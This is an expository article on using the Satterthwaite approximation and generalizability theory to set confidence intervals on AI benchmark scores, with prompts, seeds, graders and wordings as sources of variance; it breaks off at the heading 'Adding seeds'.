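# Satterthwaite degrees of freedom for confidence intervals on AI benchmark scores with prompt, seed and grader variance

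## What a confidence interval on a benchmark score has to cover

An AI benchmark is a set of test inputs and a rule for marking the answers. The inputs, or prompts, may be exam questions, coding tasks or requests that a safe model should refuse. The benchmark score is the average mark, and people use it to choose between models, track progress and judge whether a model is safe to release. Like any average over a sample, the score is uncertain, and evaluators usually express that uncertainty as a confidence interval, such as 72% plus or minus 4 points. The Satterthwaite approximation, which Franklin Satterthwaite published in 1946, helps to set the width of the interval when the uncertainty has several sources and some of them are estimated from few observations.

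Suppose a model scores 72% on 500 prompts, and the same three graders, each a person or another model, mark every answer. If a second team repeated the evaluation from scratch, several things would change, and each change would move the score. The team would write 500 new prompts of the same kind and find three other graders. The model would also produce new answers, called generations. Language models usually sample their answers at random, so even an old prompt could get a different answer. Some evaluations also have a random setting shared by a whole run, such as the seed of a training run or one random draw of worked examples placed before every prompt, and that setting would change too.

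Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates how much the choice of prompts can move a score. One model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, a fresh set of 100 questions would typically move either count by about 5, so a gap of 2 is little evidence that the second model is better. Graders can matter as much. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge 141 answers from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Changes in the wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%.

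An evaluator may have good reason to leave some sources of variance out of the interval. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the prompts in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar prompts. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval. As NIST points out in its summary of the report, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

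### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Imagine thousands of repetitions of the evaluation. The scores scatter around a long-run average, the true score, and the standard deviation of that scatter is the standard error. Nobody runs an evaluation thousands of times, so evaluators estimate the standard error from the one set of results they have. If the only thing that varies is a sample of $n$ independent prompts with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and average $\bar{s}$, the estimate is

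$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}.$$

For pass-or-fail scores, the standard error is very close to $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. A score of 72% on 500 prompts has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points.

The usual 95% confidence interval, called the normal interval, runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, because a normal distribution has 95% of its mass within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. In the example, the interval is 72% plus or minus 3.9 points. The 95% describes the procedure rather than this particular interval. Over many repeated evaluations, 95% of the intervals should contain the true score.

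Coverage is the share of a method's confidence intervals that contain the true score. If intervals labeled 95% have 80% coverage, they miss the true score one time in five, while readers expect one in twenty. Coverage is hard to check on real benchmarks because nobody knows the true score, so statisticians measure it by simulation. They fix a true score, generate many artificial evaluations from it, compute an interval for each and count how many contain that score.

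### Why a standard error from few observations needs a larger multiplier

The multiplier 1.96 would be right if the standard error were known, but an estimate based on few values can be far off. If the standard error is estimated from the average marks of three graders who happen to agree, it will be close to zero, even though a fourth grader might have disagreed with them all. For normally distributed grader effects, an estimate from three values is less than half the true standard error in 22% of evaluations. Overestimates do not make up for the resulting misses, because widening an interval that already contains the true score does not improve coverage. The normal interval based on three such values has a coverage of only 81%.

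*The Probable Error of a Mean* (1908), which William Gosset published under the pen name Student, derived the correction. It describes how the distance between the sample average and the true average is distributed when measured in units of the standard deviation estimated from the sample. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal one, and they get heavier as the sample gets smaller. For samples of ten, the normal curve gives odds of about 7,000 to 1 that the true average lies no more than 1.3 sample standard deviations above the sample average, but the real odds are about 550 to 1.

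The derivation assumes normally distributed observations. Student also tested the result on real data, drawing 750 random samples of four from the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals. Neither measurement followed a normal curve exactly, but this seemed to make very little difference.

The modern form of the correction replaces 1.96 with a multiplier from Student's t distribution. The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, which is the number of independent pieces of information behind the variance estimate. Three values give two degrees of freedom because their deviations from their average sum to zero, so two of the deviations determine the third. In general, $k$ values give $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The multipliers below come from the table that NIST (2015) publishes for measurement laboratories.

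| Values behind the standard error | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier for 95% | Width relative to the normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12.71 | 6.5 times |
| 3 | 2 | 4.30 | 2.2 times |
| 5 | 4 | 2.78 | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 9 | 2.26 | 1.15 times |
| 31 | 30 | 2.04 | 1.04 times |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.96 | 1 |

An example shows why the first row is so extreme. If two training seeds give scores of 70% and 74%, the average is 72% and the estimated standard error is 2 points. Student showed that there is a 50% chance that the true average lies between two such observations. To raise that chance to 95%, the interval has to extend 25 points on either side of the average, because two runs give very little information about how much runs vary.

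The extra width that comes from having few degrees of freedom shrinks quickly as they increase, and hardly any is left by 30. According to NIST's guidance on expressing uncertainty, a multiplier of 2 may be inadequate for a 95% interval below about 11 degrees of freedom.

### The standard interval in AI evaluation

Much of today's practice goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). At the time, most benchmark tables had no error bars, and developers just put the highest score in bold. Miller assumes that the prompts are a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of prompts. The true score is then the average over that population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to the paper, describes this as the underlying skill without the "luck of the draw".

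Given that assumption, the central limit theorem applies. The average of many independent draws with finite variance is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of the individual scores. Miller therefore recommends the standard error formula above and an interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

The formula needs independent prompts, and many benchmarks violate this. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage gets several prompts wrong at once, so the benchmark holds less information than its number of prompts suggests. For such cases Miller recommends a clustered standard error:

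$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{i<j} d_{ci}\,d_{cj},$$

where $d_{ci}$ is the deviation of prompt $i$ in cluster $c$ from the average score $\bar{s}$. The added term multiplies the deviations of every pair of prompts within a cluster. If prompts about the same passage tend to land on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of 3.05. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, the factor was 1.88. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, it was only 1.10.

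When the model answers each prompt several times, the evaluator should average the answers to each prompt and compute the standard error across those averages. Treating every answer as a separate prompt would overstate how much information the answers provide. When two models take the same benchmark, the evaluator should apply the formula to the prompt-by-prompt differences in their scores, because this cancels much of the chance variation from the choice of prompts.

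This method is sound for the case it addresses. It already covers the randomness of generations, since an unlucky answer to one prompt contributes to the spread of scores across prompts. Using 1.96 instead of Student's t multiplier makes little difference when there are many prompts or clusters. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break European law, has 600 requests derived from 60 originals, and its intervals use the clustered standard error with 1.96. With 60 clusters, and therefore 59 degrees of freedom, Student's multiplier would be 2.00. The method is still in use. *MARO* (November 2026), an evaluation of question answering over Korean policy reports, follows Miller's recommendations and adds three runs of each configuration to check whether the comparisons are stable.

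On small benchmarks, a nominal 95% interval can contain the true score less than 95% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated pass-or-fail benchmarks with true accuracies anywhere between 0 and 1. The interval's coverage was 92.5% with 100 prompts and lower with fewer. The clustered version also fell short on small sets. Student's multiplier would not have fixed the problem at 100 prompts, where it is 1.98 instead of the normal 1.96. The shortfall there comes from the shape of pass-or-fail data, especially for scores near 0 or 1. The bootstrap, which resamples the prompts, does not fix it either. In simulations with pass-or-fail scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the plain bootstrap had a coverage of 63% with 15 prompts and 89% with 100.

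### Hundreds of prompts and three graders

A benchmark with many prompts avoids those problems, but its confidence interval can still be far too narrow. If a stricter panel of graders takes 3 points off the score of every prompt, the benchmark score falls by 3 points, but the deviations $s_i-\bar{s}$ and the standard error do not change. More generally, a shift common to all prompts does not affect the spread across prompts, whether it comes from a shared grader or a shared seed.

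Adding prompts narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the shift caused by the graders, so the interval closes in on the wrong value and covers the right one less often. In Messing's analysis of data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, the coverage of the ordinary interval fell as the number of items rose. In two other applications, on safety and on political ideology, the ordinary standard error was 53 to 70% smaller than one that also included variance from judges and wordings.

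Some evaluators make the opposite omission by running the same prompts several times and reporting the standard deviation of the run scores as the only measure of noise. This captures variation from seeds and generations but, as Wang objects, none from the choice of prompts, because the prompts never change.

Other papers report the two sources of variance separately. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares two ways of choosing training problems, on five models and 15 combinations of model and training seed. Its intervals are based on resampling the test problems and "do not incorporate training-seed variability"; it reports the results for each seed separately. The advantage of one method over the other ranged from 8.2 to 16.2 points and was positive in all 15 combinations, so its direction is hardly in doubt. However, the intervals understate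 the uncertainty about its size for a newly trained model.

The obvious fix is to estimate a variance for each source and add them up. Messing does this, then multiplies the combined standard error by 1.96. If the claim concerns only the judges on the panel, the interval is too wide, with coverage of 99 to 100% instead of 95%. If it concerns judges in general, the largest variance term in the safety example is estimated from three judges, so it has only two degrees of freedom, which the 1.96 multiplier doesn't account for.

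Suppose a model scores 72% on 500 prompts, which give a standard error of 2.0 points with 499 degrees of freedom. Suppose also that the average marks of its three graders differ enough to add a standard error of 1.5 points, with 2 degrees of freedom, and that there are no other sources of variance. Variances of independent sources add, so the combined standard error is $\sqrt{2.0^2+1.5^2}=2.5$ points. The interval is plus or minus 4.9 points with the multiplier for 499 degrees of freedom, and plus or minus 10.8 with the multiplier for 2. The first interval is too narrow because it treats the grader variance as if it were estimated from hundreds of graders, and the second is too wide because it treats the prompt variance as if it were estimated from three prompts. The right number of degrees of freedom is between 2 and 499 and depends on how much of the combined variance comes from the graders.

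## Deciding what is sampled and writing down the variance

To find out how much of the combined variance comes from the graders, an evaluator needs a formula with a term for each source. The choice of terms depends on the claim. For the model that scored 72% with three graders, the claim might be "These three graders give this model 72%." Anyone who repeated the evaluation to check that claim would use the same three graders, so differences between graders could not change the score, and the formula needs no term for them. A team checking the broader claim that competent graders would give this model 72% would find its own graders, so the formula needs a term for the variance between graders.

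Statisticians call a source of variance fixed if the claim concerns only the prompts, seeds or graders in the data, and random if these are treated as a sample from a larger population. The same data can support either kind of claim, but the confidence intervals differ.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction for trained models. A result may hold for one model "artifact" or for the training "procedure" that produced it. To study the procedure, they trained BERT, an early language model, 25 times with different seeds. They then tried to reduce gender bias using text with the gendered pronouns swapped, and compared further training on this text with training on it from scratch. Training from scratch seemed to work better, with a bias score of 0.192 against 0.256 on a test covering 60 occupations.

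The p-value, roughly the probability of a difference this large arising by chance, was 0.132 when seeds and occupations were both treated as random. It fell to 0.053 with the seeds fixed and to 0.005 with the occupations fixed. So the experiment gave strong evidence about those 60 occupations but only weak evidence about occupations in general.

A claim about a training method needs a variance term for the training seed, but an evaluation of one released model does not, because users will get that same model. *GSLM2* (2026), a study of speech models, reports confidence intervals for one saved model on a finite test set and measures how much the seeds matter in separate experiments with repeated training.

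### Are model graders fixed or random?

Researchers disagree about graders that are themselves language models. Messing classes them as fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately, while he treats prompts and wordings as random. His intervals for Chatbot Arena nevertheless include variance for generalizing to new graders. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, take the fixed view further. They define the true score as the average that a panel of five particular models would give. If only $K$ of the $K_{\text{tot}}$ panel members mark the answers, the graders contribute

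$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}$$

to the variance of the score, where $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance between the panel members. Three graders out of five contribute $\sigma_g^2/6$. All five contribute nothing, since there is then nobody left on the panel who could have given a different mark.

Graders can be treated as random because another evaluator could reasonably have picked different ones. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of school lessons, and analyzed the models and the styles of instruction given to them as samples from a wider range of choices. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, treats graders as random if the conclusion is about competent language models in general, and as fixed if it is about a specific set.

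In Kishore's simulated example, three models rate 120 pieces of student writing. Treating the graders as random gives a reliability of 0.93, meaning that 93% of the relevant variance reflects real differences between the pieces. The same ratings give 0.98 if the graders are treated as fixed, but that figure is valid only for the narrower claim about these three models.

A weakness of the random view is that nobody draws model graders at random from a list, so it is unclear what population they represent. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows that the choice of population matters. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, the best reliability a single grader can reach is 0.798 if the population is six current models, but 0.600 if it also includes a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of an existing grader served through another provider. An evaluator who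 treats graders as random should therefore describe the population, for example as "current frontier models from different developers".

A practical advantage of treating the graders as fixed is that a second team can often reproduce the panel by calling the same models. But this may not last, since companies update their models without notice, as Kishore points out. A headline such as "the model refuses 72% of harmful requests" also doesn't mention the panel, so readers will take it as a statement about the model's behavior. The graders should therefore be treated as random unless the evaluator is willing to name them in the claim.

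Human graders are usually random because a second team would have to hire other people. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its two human raters as representatives of a larger pool, and does the same with seven AI raters in a separate analysis. Human graders can also be fixed, for instance when a committee's verdict defines the correct answer.

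Neither choice accounts for errors that all graders share. In Hardy and Kim's study, the models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with those of human experts. An interval that treats model graders as random covers the score that other such graders would give, but that score may still be wrong.

### The formula for prompts, seeds and graders

Suppose an evaluation has $n$ prompts, $k$ seeds and $g$ graders. It is fully crossed if every seed's run answers every prompt and every grader marks every answer, which gives $nkg$ marks. If all three sources are random and the effects are independent, the variance of the average mark is

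$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_g^2}{g}+\frac{\sigma_{ps}^2}{nk}+\frac{\sigma_{pg}^2}{ng}+\frac{\sigma_{sg}^2}{kg}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nkg}.$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance component, the variance that one source contributes to a single mark. Components with two-letter subscripts are interactions, the variance that comes from a combination of sources.

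| Term | What varies |
|---|---|
| $\sigma_p^2/n$ | Some prompts are harder for the model than others. |
| $\sigma_s^2/k$ | Some seeds give a better run across all prompts. |
| $\sigma_g^2/g$ | Some graders are stricter across all answers. |
| $\sigma_{ps}^2/(nk)$ | A seed helps on some prompts and hurts on others. |
| $\sigma_{pg}^2/(ng)$ | A grader is harsh on particular prompts only. |
| $\sigma_{sg}^2/(kg)$ | A grader likes the answers from one seed's run more than other graders do. |
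| $\sigma_e^2/(nkg)$ | Everything else, including a grader's inconsistency when marking the same answer twice. |

The decomposition comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioral measurement. The theory, now standard in educational testing, splits measurement error by source instead of treating it as a single quantity, as classical test theory does. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), teaching material from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, describes 100 people who each complete four writing tasks, with two raters marking every text. A person's average mark can be inaccurate because the tasks were hard, because the raters were strict, or because of an interaction, such as a task that happened to suit that person. In an AI evaluation, the model replaces the person, the prompts replace the tasks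 and the graders replace the raters.

In the theory's first stage, a generalizability study estimates the variance components from the data's mean squares, which the next section introduces. In the second, a decision study puts these estimates into a formula like the one above to predict the error with other numbers of tasks or raters.

Each variance component is divided by the number of its independent draws that enter the average. With $g$ graders, the average contains $g$ draws of grader strictness. It also contains $ng$ draws of the harshness that a grader shows on one prompt only, one for each prompt-grader pair.

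More prompts never shrink $\sigma_g^2/g$ because they add no new draws of grader strictness. They don't shrink $\sigma_s^2/k$ either. If a training run happened to produce an unusually good model, the extra prompts go to that same model.

In the running example, ten times as many prompts would cut the prompts' standard error from 2.0 points to 0.6, but the combined standard error would fall only from 2.5 to 1.6. With unlimited prompts it would still be 1.5, because the graders' standard error would remain.

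In Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench results, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, scored 8.39 out of 10 with Llama 3.3 as the grader and 5.99 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 95% intervals were plus or minus 0.16 and 0.23 points, respectively. More prompts would have narrowed both intervals but not the gap between the two scores.

With a single model, $\sigma_g^2$ includes variation in both graders' general strictness and any special leniency towards that model, because the data cannot separate them. When two models are compared, general strictness cancels out if the same graders mark both. Anand shows that the special leniency remains and that its variance term does not depend on the number of prompts.

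The last component, $\sigma_e^2$, also mixes two things: random grader inconsistency and the three-way interaction of prompt, seed and grader. They can't be separated if each grader marks each answer only once, so Anand collected three marks per answer from each grader. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were stored copies of an earlier response, which made the graders look perfectly consistent. A confidence interval doesn't require separating the two parts, because they have the same denominator when each grader marks each answer once.

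### Adapting the formula to the claim

A term drops out of the formula when the claim fixes every source in it. If the claim fixes only the graders, $\sigma_g^2/g$ is the only term that drops out. The term $\sigma_{pg}^2/(ng)$ stays because new prompts would bring new disagreements among the same graders.

If the claim concerns one released model and one named panel of graders, both seeds and graders are fixed. The terms $\sigma_s^2/k$, $\sigma_g^2/g$ and $\sigma_{sg}^2/(kg)$ then disappear, and every remaining term has $n$ in its denominator. Miller's recommended standard error, computed from the spread of the prompt averages, therefore accounts for all the remaining variance.

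Dropping a variance term is justified only if the evaluator narrows the claim to match. Evaluations with a single grader often have to drop the grader term. Since $g=1$, the component $\sigma_g^2$ enters the score's variance undivided, but it can't be estimated from the data without a second grader for comparison. NCME calls this "the problem of one" and warns that analyses that leave the source out give biased error estimates. The evaluator has to either add graders or state that the score applies only to this grader.

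### Generations and other nested sources

Generations are nested in prompts, not crossed with them, because each prompt has its own set of generations. When a model answers each prompt three times, the first answer to prompt 1 does not correspond to the first answer to prompt 2.

Suppose that the model gives $m$ independent generations per prompt, and leave seeds and graders aside for now. If $\sigma_{\text{gen}}^2$ is the average variance between answers to the same prompt, the variance of the score is

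$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_p^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{gen}}^2}{m}\right).$$

The bracketed term is the variance of a prompt's average mark. The sample variance of the $n$ prompt averages estimates this whole term, including the generation noise, with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, however small $m$ is. With 500 prompts, the multiplier for a 95% interval is practically 1.96, even with one generation per prompt.

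Sampling few generations per prompt therefore widens the interval but does not make it understate the uncertainty. In Miller's example of a pass-or-fail benchmark, the model's chance of passing is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across prompts, so $\sigma_p^2$ is 1/12 and $\sigma_{\text{gen}}^2$ is 1/6. With 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for one generation per prompt, 1.8 for two and 1.3 for an unlimited number. Each of these is the correct standard error for its design. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 answers from two generations per prompt as independent would wrongly get 1.6 instead of 1.8.

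If the prompts are fixed, $\sigma_p^2$ drops out of the variance and only $\sigma_{\text{gen}}^2/(nm)$ remains, so the generation noise needs its own estimate. Wang considers it appropriate to treat the prompts as fixed for a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems, where nothing beyond the list matters. What NIST calls benchmark accuracy also treats the prompts as fixed, and the usual interval is too wide for it.

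The crossed formula also includes the variance from generations. If each seed's run answers every prompt once and all graders mark that answer, a lucky answer raises every grader's mark. This luck is specific to one prompt and one seed, so its variance is part of $\sigma_{ps}^2$.

Graders can be nested too. For the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, NCME describes a design in which different raters mark each essay. If each benchmark prompt had its own $r$ graders, the graders would contribute $(\sigma_g^2+\sigma_{pg}^2)/(nr)$. Because each grader would see only one prompt, general strictness couldn't be separated from harshness on that prompt, and the contributions of both would shrink as prompts were added. In the running example, three new graders for every prompt would reduce the contribution of grader strictness from 1.5 points to 0.07. The spread of the prompt averages would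 include this contribution, with 499 degrees of freedom. But the design needs 1,500 graders, which is conceivable for crowd workers but not for frontier models.

Dividing the prompts among three graders is much cheaper but does not have this effect. Each grader's strictness still shifts a third of the marks, so the average still depends on only three draws of grader strictness, and $\sigma_g^2/3$ remains in its variance. Zhu and colleagues recommend a version of this design in which graders take turns through the benchmark, and show that it cancels the differences between graders. That result holds for the average of a fixed panel. If the three graders represent a larger population, the panel as a whole may still be too strict.

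### What counts as a seed

The word "seed" causes confusion because software uses it for any number that starts a random number generator. The variance formula depends on whether the random setting affects many prompts together. Wang's seed changes with every question. Its effects are independent across prompts, so here it counts as a generation.

Training seeds are different. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model (training it further) repeatedly, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of some weights and the order of the training data. The benchmark stayed the same and the model always chose its most likely next word, so neither prompts nor generations could cause differences between runs. The runs still differed by about twice as much as the benchmark's sampling error would suggest. A randomly drawn set of worked examples shared by all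 prompts can act in the same way, since a good set may help on every prompt.

An evaluator who runs one trained model ten times has ten generations per prompt but only one training seed. The extra runs reduce $\sigma_{\text{gen}}^2/(nm)$, but they contain no information about how another training run would have turned out.

Some training has several random stages, which may also be nested. For their bias test, Sellam and colleagues trained five small classifiers on top of each of the 25 BERT models, giving 125 runs but only 25 independent draws of the outer seed. They average over the inner runs first and treat the 25 outer seeds as the sample because, as with generations, the spread of the outer averages already contains the inner noise.

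For the same reason, repeated calls to one model grader do not count as extra graders. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the scores of three graders varied two to four times as much as those of one grader over ten repeats. In Kishore's simulation, the ratings from each combination of grader and wording agreed almost perfectly over five runs, with a median agreement coefficient of 0.93, but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once the calculation allowed for the use of other graders and wordings.

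### Wordings as a fourth source

A benchmark usually puts the same instruction around every prompt, such as "Answer with a single letter". Another wording might raise or lower the whole score, so wording is a possible source of variance, like the seed or the grader. If an evaluation crosses $w$ wordings with everything else, the formula gains a term $\sigma_w^2/w$ and interactions such as $\sigma_{pw}^2/(nw)$, which covers wordings that help only on particular prompts. The rule for denominators does not change. With four crossed sources, the full formula has 15 terms instead of seven, though many may be negligible. Instructions to a model grader can vary in the same way, and they are a separate source if the evaluator varies them separately from the instructions to the model under test.

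If the benchmark prescribes its instruction, the prompt wording is fixed and the claim is about performance under that instruction. If users will phrase their requests in many ways, wording should be a random factor, and the evaluator needs at least two wordings to estimate its variance.

The evaluator must also decide which wordings count as the same test. For graders' instructions, Kishore allows a new wording to change the order or the framing but not the marking criteria, since an added criterion makes it a different test. But near-identical paraphrases hide variance that real alternatives would show.

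The choice of what to sample can largely determine the result. In his analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, Messing left out a prompt wording that did not ask for a letter as the answer, because many responses to it were cut off before they reached one. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off responses wrong, wordings would have accounted for 70% of the variance of the score.

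## The Satterthwaite formula and how to apply it

After choosing a variance formula, an evaluator needs to estimate the variance and use the Satterthwaite formula to find the degrees of freedom of that estimate. In the running example, where 500 prompts contribute a standard error of 2.0 points and three graders contribute 1.5, the formula gives 15 degrees of freedom. The multiplier is then 2.13, and the interval is plus or minus 5.3 points. The two extremes, 499 and 2 degrees of freedom, gave intervals of plus or minus 4.9 and 10.8 points, respectively.

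### Matching a chi-square distribution

A mean square is a sum of squared deviations for one source, divided by its degrees of freedom. If the effects are normally distributed, a mean square follows a scaled chi-square distribution. The chi-square distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom is the distribution of a sum of $\nu$ squared independent standard normal variables, and it has mean $\nu$ and variance $2\nu$. For a mean square $MS_i$ with expected value $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$ degrees of freedom, this means

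$$\frac{\nu_i\,MS_i}{\mu_i}\sim\chi^2_{\nu_i},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(MS_i)=\frac{2\mu_i^2}{\nu_i}.$$

The standard deviation of a mean square is 6% of its expected value with 499 degrees of freedom and 100% with 2 degrees of freedom.

The estimated variance of a benchmark score is a weighted sum of mean squares, $\hat V=\sum a_i MS_i$. A sum of independent scaled chi-square variables has a scaled chi-square distribution only if they all have the same scale, and the mean squares of an evaluation rarely do. Satterthwaite (1941), in *Synthesis of Variance*, worked out the exact distribution for two terms with even degrees of freedom and found it "too complicated for practical use". He approximated it with the scaled chi-square distribution that has the same mean and variance.

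The mean of $\hat V$ is $V=\sum a_i\mu_i$. If the mean squares are independent, their variances add, so the variance of $\hat V$ is $\sum 2(a_i\mu_i)^2/\nu_i$. A scaled chi-square variable with mean $V$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom has variance $2V^2/\nu$. Setting the two variances equal and solving for $\nu$ gives $V^2/\sum\left[(a_i\mu_i)^2/\nu_i\right]$. The expected values $\mu_i$ are unknown, so the evaluator puts the observed mean squares in their place:

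$$\nu=\frac{\left(\sum a_i MS_i\right)^2}{\sum (a_i MS_i)^2/\nu_i}.$$

The Satterthwaite interval is the score plus or minus $t_\nu\sqrt{\hat V}$, where $t_\nu$ is Student's multiplier for $\nu$ degrees of freedom. In the running example the two terms $a_iMS_i$ are the squared standard errors, 4.0 and 2.25, so

$$\nu=\frac{(4.0+2.25)^2}{4.0^2/499+2.25^2/2}=15.2.$$

Statistical software accepts fractional degrees of freedom. With a printed table, rounding down is the cautious choice. *A Corrected Welch–Satterthwaite Equation* (von Davier, 2026) shows that multiplying all the weights by the same constant leaves $\nu$ unchanged, so the scores can be in either points or fractions.

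If all the weights are positive, $\nu$ lies between the smallest $\nu_i$ and the sum of them all. To see why, write $w_i$ for the share of $\hat V$ that comes from term $i$, so that the shares add up to 1 and $1/\nu=\sum w_i^2/\nu_i$. This sum is at most $1/\nu_{\min}$, because the squares of the shares add up to at most 1, so $\nu$ is at least $\nu_{\min}$. For the upper limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

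$$1=\left(\sum \frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\nu_i}}\sqrt{\nu_i}\right)^2\le\left(\sum\frac{w_i^2}{\nu_i}\right)\left(\sum\nu_i\right),$$

so $\nu$ is at most $\sum\nu_i$. It falls to the lower limit when the source with the fewest degrees of freedom supplies all the variance. It reaches the upper limit when each source's share is proportional to its degrees of freedom.

At that upper limit the scales are equal and the approximation is exact. Satterthwaite compared the approximate and exact distributions in five cases away from the limit and judged the agreement good enough for significance tests. In a case with 6 and 4 degrees of freedom, the formula gives 7.7, but 9.0 would have fitted better at the lower end of the distribution, which matters most for Student's t. The 95% multiplier is 2.32 with 7.7 degrees of freedom and 2.26 with 9.0, so the formula made the interval slightly too wide.

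*Explicit Gamma-Stein Bounds for Satterthwaite's Approximation* (Bailly, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general bound on the approximation's error for positive weights. The bound depends on how much the terms differ in scale, which here means their contribution to the variance per degree of freedom. In the running example, the graders contribute 1.1 squared points per degree of freedom and the prompts 0.008. The bound on the average gap between the exact and approximate distributions is then 7.8 squared points, which is more than the estimated variance (6.25). This is too loose to show that the approximation is accurate for a benchmark with hundreds of prompts and three graders, so evidence about such cases has to come from simulation.

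### Welch's parallel work

Bailly and colleagues recount that Bernard Welch proposed matching the variance in 1938 for comparing the averages of two samples with unequal variances. The variance of the difference is a sum of two terms, one for each sample. Satterthwaite extended the method to any number of terms in 1941, and his 1946 paper made it widely known. He noted that Welch had used the approximation as a standard for judging other approximations without studying its accuracy.

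Satterthwaite also noted that the method suits what he called "random classification", which corresponds to treating a source of variance as random. His example was students from several schools that represent a population of schools.

Many textbooks call the result the Welch–Satterthwaite formula. Its best-known use outside statistics is in measurement laboratories. *An extension to GUM methodology* (Willink and Hall, 2018) describes how the international *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* uses it to combine the degrees of freedom of separate uncertainty estimates.

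### Prompts crossed with graders

Suppose $g$ graders each mark the model's answers to all $n$ prompts once, and let $x_{ij}$ be the mark that grader $j$ gives on prompt $i$. Write $\bar x_{i\cdot}$ for the average mark on prompt $i$, $\bar x_{\cdot j}$ for the average mark from grader $j$, and $\bar x$ for the benchmark score. The three mean squares are

$$MS_p=\frac{g}{n-1}\sum_i(\bar x_{i\cdot}-\bar x)^2,\qquad MS_g=\frac{n}{g-1}\sum_j(\bar x_{\cdot j}-\bar x)^2,$$

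$$MS_{pg}=\frac{1}{(n-1)(g-1)}\sum_i\sum_j(x_{ij}-\bar x_{i\cdot}-\bar x_{\cdot j}+\bar x)^2.$$

The last one measures the part of a mark that prompt difficulty and grader strictness don't explain. The expected values follow from the standard results for two crossed random sources in course notes from Purdue University. Here $\sigma_{pg}^2$ also includes random grader inconsistency.

| Mean square | Degrees of freedom | Expected value |
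|---|---|---|
| $MS_p$ | $n-1$ | $g\sigma_p^2+\sigma_{pg}^2$ |
| $MS_g$ | $g-1$ | $n\sigma_g^2+\sigma_{pg}^2$ |
| $MS_{pg}$ | $(n-1)(g-1)$ | $\sigma_{pg}^2$ |

The variance of the score is $\sigma_p^2/n+\sigma_g^2/g+\sigma_{pg}^2/(ng)$, or $(g\sigma_p^2+n\sigma_g^2+\sigma_{pg}^2)/(ng)$ over a common denominator. Adding $MS_p$ and $MS_g$ covers the first two terms but counts the interaction twice, so one $MS_{pg}$ has to come off:

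$$\hat V=\frac{MS_p+MS_g-MS_{pg}}{ng}.$$

The weights are $1/(ng)$, $1/(ng)$ and $-1/(ng)$. The common factor cancels in the formula for the degrees of freedom:

$$\nu=\frac{(MS_p+MS_g-MS_{pg})^2}{\dfrac{MS_p^2}{n-1}+\dfrac{MS_g^2}{g-1}+\dfrac{MS_{pg}^2}{(n-1)(g-1)}}.$$

All the terms in the denominator are positive, because subtracting an uncertain quantity adds uncertainty just as adding one does. The lower limit on $\nu$ no longer holds when a weight is negative, and Satterthwaite warned that negative weights can cause major errors.

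If the claim is only about the graders used, the variance estimate is $MS_p/(ng)$, with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. This is the square of the ordinary standard error computed from the prompt averages. The same formulas apply to an evaluation with $k$ training seeds and one fixed grader, with $k$ replacing $g$.

### Adding seeds

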